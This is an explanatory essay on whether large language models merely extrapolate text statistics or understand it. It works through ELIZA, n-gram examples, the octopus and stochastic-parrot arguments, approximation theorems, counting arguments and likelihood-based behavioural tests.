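# Do Large Language Models Only Extrapolate from Text Statistics? What a Claim of Machine Understanding Must Show

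## The question, the models, and three meanings of "statistical extrapolation"

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. By repeatedly choosing a continuation and adding it to the text, the program can answer questions, translate, and write essays or computer code. Some people hold that a language model only extrapolates statistically from its training text, while others hold that it understands what it reads and writes. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans from both camps. The first camp calls the models "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" (a phrase from a paper critical of ever larger models), and the second calls them "superhuman reasoners" and "proto-agents". Lin objects that each slogan exaggerates one real feature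 of the systems into an account of the whole.

Both camps are answering the question of what a program is actually doing, which anyone might ask about a chess computer or a tax calculator. Two programs from the 1960s are good practice for answering it, because people who used them thought they were clever, and their workings are simple enough to describe completely.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the better known of the two. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), it was a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. Users typed sentences, and ELIZA replied like a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains that the program scans the input for a keyword, splits the sentence with a template attached to that keyword, and fits the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that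 you hate me", one template cuts the sentence at "you" and "me", discards the opening, and inserts whatever stood between the two words into "What makes you think I … you". The program copies "hate" unchanged, as it would any other word in that position.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, ELIZA produces a seemingly insightful reply by reusing an earlier remark. Early on, the user types "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. "Bullies" matches no keyword, so the program prints the oldest entry in a queue of earlier remarks containing "my", each already rewritten with a stock opening.

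Weizenbaum reports that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, although its largest dictionary held only about 50 keywords. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the software engineer David Parnas concludes bluntly that nobody who examined the code would call the program intelligent, because it had no information about the topics it discussed and deduced nothing from what users told it. Weizenbaum is a little more careful. The rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking for someone in particular rests on a hypothesis about the world, that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind. But the hypothesis was Weizenbaum's, and the program could do nothing with it except print that reply. Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and ELIZA discarded almost everything users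 told it.

The other program ran in a small box that Robert Dupchak, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built around 1964. It played penny matching, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The box beat Parnas and the other students consistently, and they thought it was very intelligent. It only recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if patterns in them would repeat. According to Parnas, anyone who knew this could defeat the box. Such a player could set up a pattern and then break it. Seeing how the box worked undercut the students' impression of its intelligence and also let them predict where it would fail and test that prediction.

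Weizenbaum opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once someone explains how a program works, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling it intelligent. This seems fair for ELIZA because the explanation revealed only templates with a slot in the middle. But every program has an explanation, and if having one ruled out intelligence, there would be no point in looking inside.

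McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, gave programmers a related warning about names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which researchers liked to give to parts of their programs. McDermott wrote, in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, that a researcher who calls a main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats a companion example, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two named nodes. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program runs exactly as before but no longer seems to contain much knowledge of happiness. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When a program beats people on the General Language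 Understanding Evaluation, newspapers report that machines understand language.

McDermott criticized flattering names, but his rule applies equally to belittling ones. A critic who labels the loop AUTOCOMPLETE or PARROT also begs the question. Whichever kind of name we use, we still have to find out how G0034 gets from its input to its output.

### How a language model works

Nobody writes keyword lists or templates for a modern language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while the German title of one of Einstein's papers, 12 words long, breaks into 27 tokens. What the model computes is a conditional probability distribution,

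p(next token | previous tokens),

where the bar means "given". For the context "so long and thanks for", the textbook's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the context and computes a new distribution. After "all", the illustration puts "the" at 0.77. The loop ends when the program picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

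A neural network computes the distribution from the context. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, mixes in information from other positions in the text, and passes new lists to the next layer. The stored numbers are the model's parameters, which stay fixed while people use it. The network also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, that change with the input. Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

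Engineers choose the arrangement of layers. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text and at each position compare its distribution with the token that actually came next. The quantity they want to reduce, the loss, is the average over all positions of

−log p(actual next token | previous tokens).

If the text above continued with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continued with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which direction to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts the parameters, and repeats this on more text. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so two networks that compute the same probabilities in quite different ways have the same loss.

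A pretrained model continues the text it is given, which is often not useful. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further, and Jurafsky and Martin describe three more stages. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but the text consists of requests paired with good responses, and the loss is computed only on the responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the response a judge rejected to the one the judge chose.

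The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, departs furthest from matching text. The model generates its own attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest case, a response y gets a reward r(y) of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training raises the average reward over the responses the model generates. In one sample problem, Herman uses half a cup of birdseed each morning and half a cup each afternoon, and the model has to work out how much he needs for December, January and February. Any chain of working that ends in 90 cups can earn the reward, even if no person ever wrote it down.

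"Next-token prediction" can describe either the form of a model's output or the goal of its training, and the two are easy to confuse. Jurafsky and Martin remark of answering questions and following instructions that "it's all just predicting tokens". They are right about the output, since the finished model still produces a distribution over tokens at every step. But the phrase does not fully describe the goal of training, because the last stage has no target text to predict. Lin points out that the later stages change the same parameters that hold what the model learned in pretraining, so the finished model is not the original text predictor with a filter added.

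### Extrapolation from three sentences

For one kind of language model "statistical extrapolation" is literally correct, and a reader can check it by hand. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a later chapter of the same book, use a corpus of three sentences:

- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

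The simplest useful version, the bigram model, predicts each word from the one before it. To get the probability of a word w after a word v, it divides the number of times the pair "v w" occurs by the number of times v occurs. "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so p(am | I) = 2/3 and p(do | I) = 1/3. The model also treats the start and end of a sentence as words. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so p(I | start) = 2/3. One of the two occurrences of "am" ends a sentence, so p(end | am) = 1/2.

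Multiplying the probabilities at each step of a sentence gives the sentence's probability. "I am Sam" comes to 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9. The complete sentence "I am" appears nowhere in the corpus, but its probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9, twice that of a sentence that does appear, so even this tiny model does more than list what it has stored.

It breaks down on "I like green eggs and ham". The pair "I like" has a count of zero, so the whole product is zero, and the model rules out a perfectly good sentence as impossible. The standard repair is smoothing, which takes some probability from the pairs that did occur and gives it to the pairs that did not. In the add-one version, the formula becomes

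p(w | v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of v + V),

where V is the number of different words that could come next. The corpus has ten different words, and the end of the sentence makes eleven. After "I", then, the denominator is 3 + 11 = 14.

| Word after "I" | Count | Probability from counts alone | Probability after add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| am | 2 | 2/3 | 3/14 |
| do | 1 | 1/3 | 2/14 |
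| like | 0 | 0 | 1/14 |
| eggs | 0 | 0 | 1/14 |

"I like green eggs and ham" now has a probability of about two in a million, rather than zero. This is extrapolation, because the model uses counts to estimate the probability of a case they didn't include. As the last two rows show, it gives "I eggs" the same probability as "I like", because the formula doesn't distinguish verbs from nouns. Practical n-gram models use gentler smoothing, since adding one moves far too much probability to unseen pairs, but they still work from counts.

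More text and longer sequences help up to a point. The works of Shakespeare contain 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million word pairs and some 7 × 10^17 four-word sequences. Almost all of these have a count of zero, so a four-word model of Shakespeare has very few continuations to sample from. There are only six after "It cannot be", and one sentence that Jurafsky and Martin sampled from the model, "It cannot be but so", comes directly from *King John*. They also built models from *The Wall Street Journal*, and the sample sentences from the two sources had no overlap. Jurafsky and Martin call such models "pretty useless as predictors" when the text to be predicted differs that much from the text used to build them.

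### Three readings of one phrase

When somebody says that a large language model "only extrapolates statistically", they may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

People who say that a language model only extrapolates from text statistics may be describing what its developers trained it to do. This objective reading is true of a model that has only been pretrained, and no output could refute it, because it concerns the training procedure rather than the resulting model. It is incomplete for models that developers later trained by rewarding correct answers instead of likely text.

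On the surface reading, "statistical extrapolation" is a claim about how the model works. The model uses facts about which words occur together and represents nothing of what the words are about. A bigram model fits this description, but outperforming one does not refute the surface reading, because facts about which words occur together can be much richer than counts of pairs. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reader who doesn't know what "difficult" means but has seen it near "steep hill" and "decision", where "hard" also appears. The reader can infer from these shared contexts that the two words have similar meanings, even without having climbed a hill.

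To produce evidence against the surface reading, a researcher would first have to find activations that track the situation a text describes, such as who is holding the key at a given point in the story, across many different wordings. The researcher would then have to change those activations and see the model's answers change to fit the altered situation. Without that second step, the activations might match the situation but play no part in the answer. ELIZA would fail at the first step, because no part of the program represents a frightened man after it reads "My father is afraid of everybody".

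On the reach reading, a model succeeds only on tasks close to its training data. Success on a task unlike anything in that data would count against this reading, but "close" is not defined. The three-sentence model gave 2/9 to a sentence missing from its training data, which is unimpressive because every pair in it had appeared there. When a large model is trained on trillions of tokens, a determined critic can nearly always find some way in which a new problem resembles an old one. Unless the critic says in advance what counts as close, no result could count against the claim.

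One of these readings can be true while another is false. Suppose developers train a network purely to predict the text of worked sums, and it learns a general method for carrying digits. The objective reading is true of this network, but the surface reading is false, and so is the reach reading if the method works on sums longer than any in the text. Another network might keep an accurate internal chessboard, but only for positions like those in its training games. The reach reading would then be true even though the surface reading is false. ELIZA partly shows that a shallow method can have a long reach, because its template for sentences beginning "I am" produces a passable reply to endless sentences that Weizenbaum never thought of. Arguments go wrong when someone establishes one reading and then assumes another, most often by starting from the undisputed fact that pretraining rewards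 prediction and concluding that the model does nothing internally but associate words.

### The level in dispute

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The computational level describes the task. The algorithmic level describes what the system represents and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level describes the physical parts, or for software the individual operations, that carry out those steps.

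At the top level, a chess program receives a position and returns a move meant to win. At the bottom level, it is machine code running on a processor. Neither description explains how it picks the move. One program might look positions up in an enormous table. Another might try possible moves, score the resulting positions by adding up the value of the pieces, and choose the best. Both could run on the same laptop and play identical moves through a well-known opening. If an opponent made a strange but sound move early on, the first program would fail because its table has no entry for the new position. The second would cope, but it would still fall into a trap that closes one move beyond the depth of its search. Someone who wants to predict either program's mistakes needs a description at the algorithmic level, just as Dupchak's opponents did.

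For a large language model, we know the top and bottom levels. Developers know what they trained it to do, and anyone who has the parameters can print every multiplication the network performs. For models like Llama, anyone can get the parameters. We don't know the middle level, the method the network uses, because no one designed it. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the loss fell, but it didn't produce a description of the method those numbers carry out.

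"It just predicts the next word" describes a model at the top level, and "it just multiplies matrices" describes it at the bottom. Both descriptions can be true of a network whether it works like a lookup table, works like a search, or keeps track of who is holding the key. The surface reading and the claim that the model understands are both about the middle level, the algorithm the network runs. People who claim that the model understands still have to say which algorithms would count as understanding.

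## What can be inferred from how the models are built and trained

Several well-known arguments try to infer a model's method from its training task and its arithmetic, without looking inside the network. Sceptics use them to conclude that the method can't involve understanding, and the most famous sceptical argument is about an octopus.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper about natural language understanding, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

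O handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks for an opinion. O has never seen a coconut or rope and can't build the catapult to test it, so the best it can do is reply as B used to about A's other inventions. A may well be satisfied with that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. According to Bender and Koller, O has nothing useful to offer.

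The story illustrates an argument from definitions. Form, as Bender (2024) summarises it in slides for linguists, covers marks on a page, bytes, and the movements people make when they speak or sign. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which in communication is the speaker's intent. It can be written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent. The training text contains a huge number of expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". If the argument works, it applies to any network of any size and doesn't need an experiment to support it.

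But the claim that the octopus could not help with the bear is a prediction about performance, which experiments can check. Bender and Koller also predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI released the year their paper appeared and had trained only to predict text, could already do sums like this easily.

I think the argument goes wrong in the step from "the text contains no intents" to "nobody could work out from the text what it is about".

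Bender and Koller consider a model that is trained on Java code from the web and then asked what a program will print. The code is pure form, but some of it consists of unit tests, short programs that state what output another program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could get the meaning of the code from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That requirement does not follow from the definition of form. A network that can work out what a program does will predict the stated output better, and whether training produces such a network is an empirical question.

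The same goes for bears, since O listened to two people chatting, while a large model's training text includes hunting manuals and accounts of bear attacks. Models trained with checkable rewards also get information that no text contained, namely whether their own answers were right. The argument is stronger when limited to reference. A model that has only read about coconuts has had no contact with one, and some philosophers think a system can't refer to coconuts without such contact, however well it uses the word.

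### What the parrot phrase claims

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument a slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote mostly about other things, such as the cost of training and the biases in undocumented web text, but they also described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine, "without any reference to meaning".

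Bender, Gebru and colleagues rely partly on experiments. Models such as Google's BERT had done well on tests of language understanding, but did worse once researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. This is evidence about those particular models and tests. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also repeat the argument from form. Finally, they argue that readers supply an intention that isn't there, because people understand each other by guessing at intentions and shared knowledge, and do the same with a machine's text. When GPT-3 was given some questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, for example, it continued in the same format with a detailed biography of the group's leader. The result looks coherent, but they reply that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

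Users of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA saw a mind in its text, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of a chatbot. But the ELIZA case doesn't tell us what a given chatbot is doing. If people would see a mind in fluent text whether or not anything lay behind it, their impression isn't evidence either way.

Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, complains that people often mean quite different things by "stochastic parrots", and separates seven claims. The last column of the table below adds what would help to decide each claim.

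| Claim about language models | Manheim's verdict | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| They are tables of transitions between tokens | Dead | The number of possible contexts |
| Training gives them only brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead | Tests on unfamiliar problems |
| They reach answers by the wrong kind of process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Measurements inside the network, and a definition of reasoning |
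| Their parameters are fixed, so they can't revise beliefs | Dead | Whether using new information in a prompt counts as revision |
| They have no goals | Ill | Behaviour on long tasks, and a definition of a goal |
| Nobody can hold them accountable for what they write | Caged, but unkillable | How society treats them |
| They lack some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable | No test of ability |

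Manheim worries that a critic who loses on one of these can move to another without admitting it. Defenders of the models also treat winning on one as winning on another. Showing that a model is not a table of transitions does not show that it reasons, and a model could reason flawlessly without anyone holding it responsible for anything.

The first verdict needs a qualification, because Manheim's claim that language models are not Markov chains (processes whose next state depends only on the current one) is not strictly true. A model with a limited context window is a Markov chain if the "state" is everything in the window. But so is any program with limited memory, including a chess program, so the label is not very informative. Manheim is right to reject the idea that the model stores a list of how often one state followed another. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects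 that the 2021 paper never made this claim, since it describes big steps from n-gram models to modern ones. If so, the paper made only the weaker claim that a model predicts tokens from their context, which is close to the objective reading.

Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, have since taken different positions. According to Manheim, Bender and Hanna still call the models souped-up autocomplete in a 2025 book. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) still applies the phrase to language models but says that it doesn't cover AI systems as a whole. (She is not the Mitchell who wrote about the names of benchmarks.) She also says that the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

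Her distinction affects what counts as evidence. If an assistant passes a sum to a calculator and prints the result, the right answer is evidence about the assistant but not about the language model's arithmetic. The distinction has also affected how critics talk. *On Flocks* describes its author's decision to stop using the parrot image for agents, systems in which models carry out tasks with other software, and gives Mitchell's post as one reason. But the distinction doesn't settle whether the language model itself only stitches forms together, which still depends on the method it uses.

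### Do we already know how they work?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think there is no such open question. They write that we know the structure of these networks "because we designed and built them". They add that we also know what the networks are for and what function their developers intended them to approximate. In their view, people who call the networks black boxes are selling them by making them mysterious.

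They are right about much of this. A double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, swings so chaotically that nobody can predict where it will be in a few minutes, but physicists understand it well. So a network isn't a mystery just because we can't predict its output. And not knowing how a program works is no reason to think it has a mind.

Everything on their list describes the task or the arithmetic, so we can't infer from it which algorithm the network runs. The programmer of an ordinary chess program can say whether it searches or looks positions up, but a trained network has no such programmer to ask, because training set its parameters.

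Guest and colleagues have an argument against this too. A unit in a neural network does much the same thing as logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

Everyone agrees that we understand logistic regression. If we understand one unit, they ask, why not thousands?

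A small example shows what changes. Suppose a unit has to decide whether a remark is unfavourable. The first input, x₁, is 1 if the remark contains "not", and the second, x₂, is 1 if the adjective is "bad" and 0 if it is "good". The unit should give a probability above one half for "bad" and "not good", and below one half for "good" and "not bad". The probability exceeds one half exactly when the total in the exponent's brackets is positive, so the weights must satisfy:

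- good: b < 0
- not good: w₁ + b > 0
- bad: w₂ + b > 0
- not bad: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

Three ordinary logistic units can handle "not bad". The first responds if at least one of the inputs is 1, the second responds if both are, and the third responds if the first unit is on and the second is off. The ability comes from how the units are connected, so someone who knew all about a single unit would still have to work out what the three compute together. Researchers have yet to do most of that work for networks with billions of parameters.

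Guest and colleagues, who compare networks to databases, acknowledge that the data a network has stored in compressed form remthe unknown part. But compressing data can involve finding the rules behind it. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the writer Ted Chiang imagines compressing a file of a million worked sums. The best way is probably to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could also do sums that were never in the file. Engineers write a database's search method separately and can explain it, whereas a network's way of storing and retrieving data comes out of training along with the data. Calling a network a database therefore doesn't explain how it stores and retrieves data.

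### What a network could compute

Three units can do what one can't, and a very large number can do far more. The universal approximation theorem covers networks with a single layer of units between input and output. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, keeping the error within any chosen margin at every input in that range.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. A unit with a very large weight acts as a step, with an output of nearly 0 when the input is below some value and nearly 1 when it is above. Subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow block. A network with enough of these blocks side by side, each scaled to the right height, can match any curve as closely as required.

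A second set of results concerns Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of steps, which limits what it can compute before producing a token. But each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can use the text to store intermediate results. Researchers have proved that a fixed network can perform any computation in this way if the text can be as long as necessary. In practice, context windows are limited, as is the memory of ordinary computers.

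These theorems refute the sceptical claim that a machine made of weighted sums can only register correlations, but they don't show what a particular model does. The network of narrow blocks is in effect a table of the function's values, with one block per entry, so the theorem covers lookup tables as well as clever algorithms. It also proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

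Training can have great difficulty finding a rule that a network is able to represent. Suppose the input is a random string of a hundred zeros and ones, and the right answer depends on whether ten particular positions contain an odd number of ones. A tiny circuit can compute this, and a network could easily contain one. But any nine of the ten positions reveal nothing about the answer, so a network that has found most of them does no better than chance, and gradient descent gets almost no guidance. Protein folding looks far more complicated, yet networks have learned to predict it very well. Nobody has a general theory that predicts which solutions training will find in a large network.

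### From the training objective to the method

The training objective, predicting text, may limit what the model could be doing. Sceptics infer from it that the model does something shallow. Some defenders of the models infer the opposite, because text has causes and predicting it well may require working them out.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two primes with the smaller one first, and one line reads 8633, 89, 97. The person who wrote this line only had to multiply two primes, but a model predicting it has to get from 8633 to 89, which means factoring the number. With large enough primes, factoring becomes practically impossible using known methods on ordinary computers, while writing the line stays easy. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, since its author only had to report what happened, but a model has to predict it.

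A program trained to imitate people can become better than the people it imitates, contrary to a common belief. Predicting what someone wrote can be much harder than writing it, and the training objective doesn't limit the program to human ability.

But the training objective sets no minimum for what a model must learn either. If each number in the example is one token, a model that guesses evenly among the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor of a number as large as 8633 has a loss of ln 24, or about 3.18, on that factor. Checking the digits rules out 2, 3 and 5, which lowers the loss to ln 21, or about 3.04. Full factoring lowers it to zero. If such a line appears once in a billion tokens, even perfect factoring lowers the average loss by only about three billionths. Because the network has a limited number of parameters, training will usually lower the average more by improving predictions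 of common tokens, such as commas.

Predicting some texts perfectly requires solving the problems behind them, but no model predicts perfectly. Solving those problems would lower a model's loss, but that doesn't mean a trained model has solved them, or even that it can. Training has a fair chance of finding a general method if the method lowers the loss on a lot of text, fits in the network and can be reached by small improvements. Researchers have to find out empirically how often all three conditions hold.

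Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues against the sceptical inference by analogy. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander finds a closer parallel in the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting its errors. People who learned arithmetic with such a brain still work through steps such as carrying the one. Alexander argues that calling a brain or a language model "just" a predictor confuses the process that built it with what it does.

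This works as an objection to the inference. Alexander also points to work at Anthropic on how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found a mechanism that nobody could have inferred from the training objective. The model tracks its position in the line with numbers that trace a curved path through a space of about six dimensions, and compares that position with the line's length by something like a rotation.

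Alexander goes further and says that the inside of a model probably looks like a world-model, as a person's does. The analogy with evolution doesn't support that conclusion, because evolution also shaped bacteria for survival and reproduction, and bacteria don't do maths. An optimiser with a simple goal can produce something that thinks or something that doesn't, and we find out which by examining the result.

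Such comparisons also face a moral objection. Bender (2025), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, argues that describing brains as computers gives machines too much credit and people too little, and that it has helped to justify treating some people as less than fully human. That may be a good reason to be careful with the comparison, but it has no bearing on whether a training objective reveals the method a model learns.

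### Why the model can't be a table

One thing about the method does follow from simple counting. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 20 tokens, shorter than many sentences. The number of possible contexts is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Llama 3.1's training text, at something over 15 trillion tokens, contains at most about 1.5 × 10¹³ stretches of 20 tokens. A table of observed contexts would be empty almost everywhere.

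Most of those 10⁹⁴ contexts are gibberish that no user will ever type. If only ten tokens are plausible at each step, 10²⁰ contexts remain, still nearly seven million times as many as the training text could contain. With only three plausible tokens per step, as in a legal formula or a standard email, there are about 3.5 billion, and the training text could in principle cover them all. So the argument fails for short, predictable text, where a model could be looking up its answer. But it holds for longer contexts. Even with three choices per step, 100 tokens allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ contexts, and people routinely give models thousands of tokens.

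The network is also too small to hold the table. Llama 3.1 405B has about one parameter for every 37 tokens of its training text. A 16-bit parameter takes up about as much space as the ID of one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Without compression, the parameters could therefore hold less than a thirtieth of the text, and that would leave no space for a program to search it.

The philosopher Ned Block made a table of this kind famous in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined that programmers list every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour, and that a machine replies only by searching the list. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, would pass an hour-long test of conversation. Block judged that it has the intelligence of a toaster,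 and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His argument requires only that a machine that looks up whole conversations be conceivable. Nobody could build one, because there are too many possible conversations to store. A real machine that converses sensibly for an hour on whatever the judge brings up must therefore use a more compact method, so good conversation is better evidence of intelligence in practice than in principle.

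But "something more economical" is a broad description that includes compressed text statistics. An n-gram model has no entry for most 20-token contexts, so it predicts from only the last few tokens. A network can do much better while still relying on facts about which words occur together. If it gives similar internal numbers to words that share contexts, such as "difficult" and "hard", what it learns about one carries over to the other. Statistics compressed in this way can cover an unlimited number of new sentences.

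The counting argument rules out a lookup table but not the surface reading, because heuristics also cover new cases. For example, a rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun can choose between "is" and "are" in any sentence, and it is usually right. After "the keys to the cabinet" it gives "is", whereas a model that parsed the sentence correctly would give "are". On most text, though, the two would give the same answer. If a user makes up a soldier's name and a model correctly summarises a story about that soldier, the model can't have looked the name up. But the name's novelty proves little, because ELIZA also copied words into its replies that Weizenbaum had never put in its dictionary.

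### Interpolation and extrapolation

On the reach reading, a model succeeds only near its training data. This claim needs a measure of nearness, and people often use a geometric one when they say that neural networks can interpolate between examples but can't extrapolate beyond them.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation and extrapolation geometrically. It treats each example as a point whose coordinates are its numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three points not in a line is a triangle.

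With many coordinates, almost everything is outside. To see why, draw 1,000 training numbers at random and then one more from the same source. The new number falls outside the range of the others only if it is the largest or smallest of all 1,001, so it falls inside with probability 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. Now give each example 1,000 independent coordinates. A point inside the hull must be within the training range on every one of them, and the probability of that is

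(999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135.

Being within range on every coordinate is still much easier than being inside the hull, because the corners of a box lie outside a ball that touches all its sides. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed before a new one is likely to fall inside their hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d. At 200 dimensions this is about 6 × 10²⁷, hundreds of trillions of times the number of tokens in Llama's training text. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found that test pictures in standard photograph collections practically always lie outside the hull of the training pictures, even though networks classify many of them correctly.

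On this definition, "neural networks only interpolate" is false, but that doesn't support the opposing view, because the definition has little to do with what people mean by going beyond the data. If one pixel in a training photograph is made brighter than it is in any training photograph, the new picture is outside the hull, though recognising it would be unimpressive. An equal blend of two training photographs, one of a cat and one of a bridge, is inside the hull, however strange it looks. Even a program that only copies the label of the most similar stored picture "extrapolates" on nearly every test. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun conclude that the geometric definition is a poor guide to how well a system generalises.

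Nearness is even harder to define for text, because sentences have no coordinates until a network assigns them, and the average of two sentences is not a sentence. Any useful measure of nearness has to take into account the method a program uses. A three-digit sum is completely new for a program that has stored the answers to all two-digit sums, but for a program that carries digits it is the same task with one more step. Testing a program on three-digit sums can therefore show which method it uses.

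## Behavioural tests that separate memory from ability

A three-digit sum would reveal more about a language model's method than most of what people see it do. For example, a model will explain clearly and confidently how a heart valve works, but it would probably do so whether it could reason about valves or had only absorbed how people write about them.

### How much fluency proves

Evidence for a claim is strong when we would see it much more often if the claim were true than if it were false. For the claim that a system has some ability, the likelihood ratio measures this:

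P(behaviour | ability) / P(behaviour | no ability).

The updated odds that the system has the ability are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can reason about heart valves. A model with the ability would write a fluent explanation 98% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so seeing a fluent explanation raises the person's estimate from 50% to 52%. Suppose the person instead makes up a valve with a strange defect and asks what happens to the pressure on each side. A model with the ability would get this right 80% of the time, and a model without it 5% of the time. The ratio for a right answer is 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises the estimate from 50% to 94%. The ratio for a wrong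 answer is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 17%.

Fluency is much better evidence of understanding in people than in language models. Hardly anyone who knows nothing about hearts can talk like a cardiologist for ten minutes, so fluency without understanding is improbable in a person. Training on human text makes it probable in a model, because people who had the relevant abilities wrote much of that text, and pretraining rewards the network for producing what they would have written, by whatever method it can find. The likelihood ratio for fluency, which is its probability given understanding divided by its probability without understanding, therefore moves towards 1. It need not reach 1, because some text is very hard to predict without working something out, and a long, consistent answer about an unusual case is stronger evidence than a paragraph any textbook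 could supply.

"No ability" could mean that the model is recalling an answer, applying a heuristic or guessing, and a good test makes the most likely of these produce a wrong answer. A heuristic that gets one question right may also get similar ones right, so twenty right answers are not twenty separate pieces of evidence, and we can't combine them by multiplying twenty 16s together.

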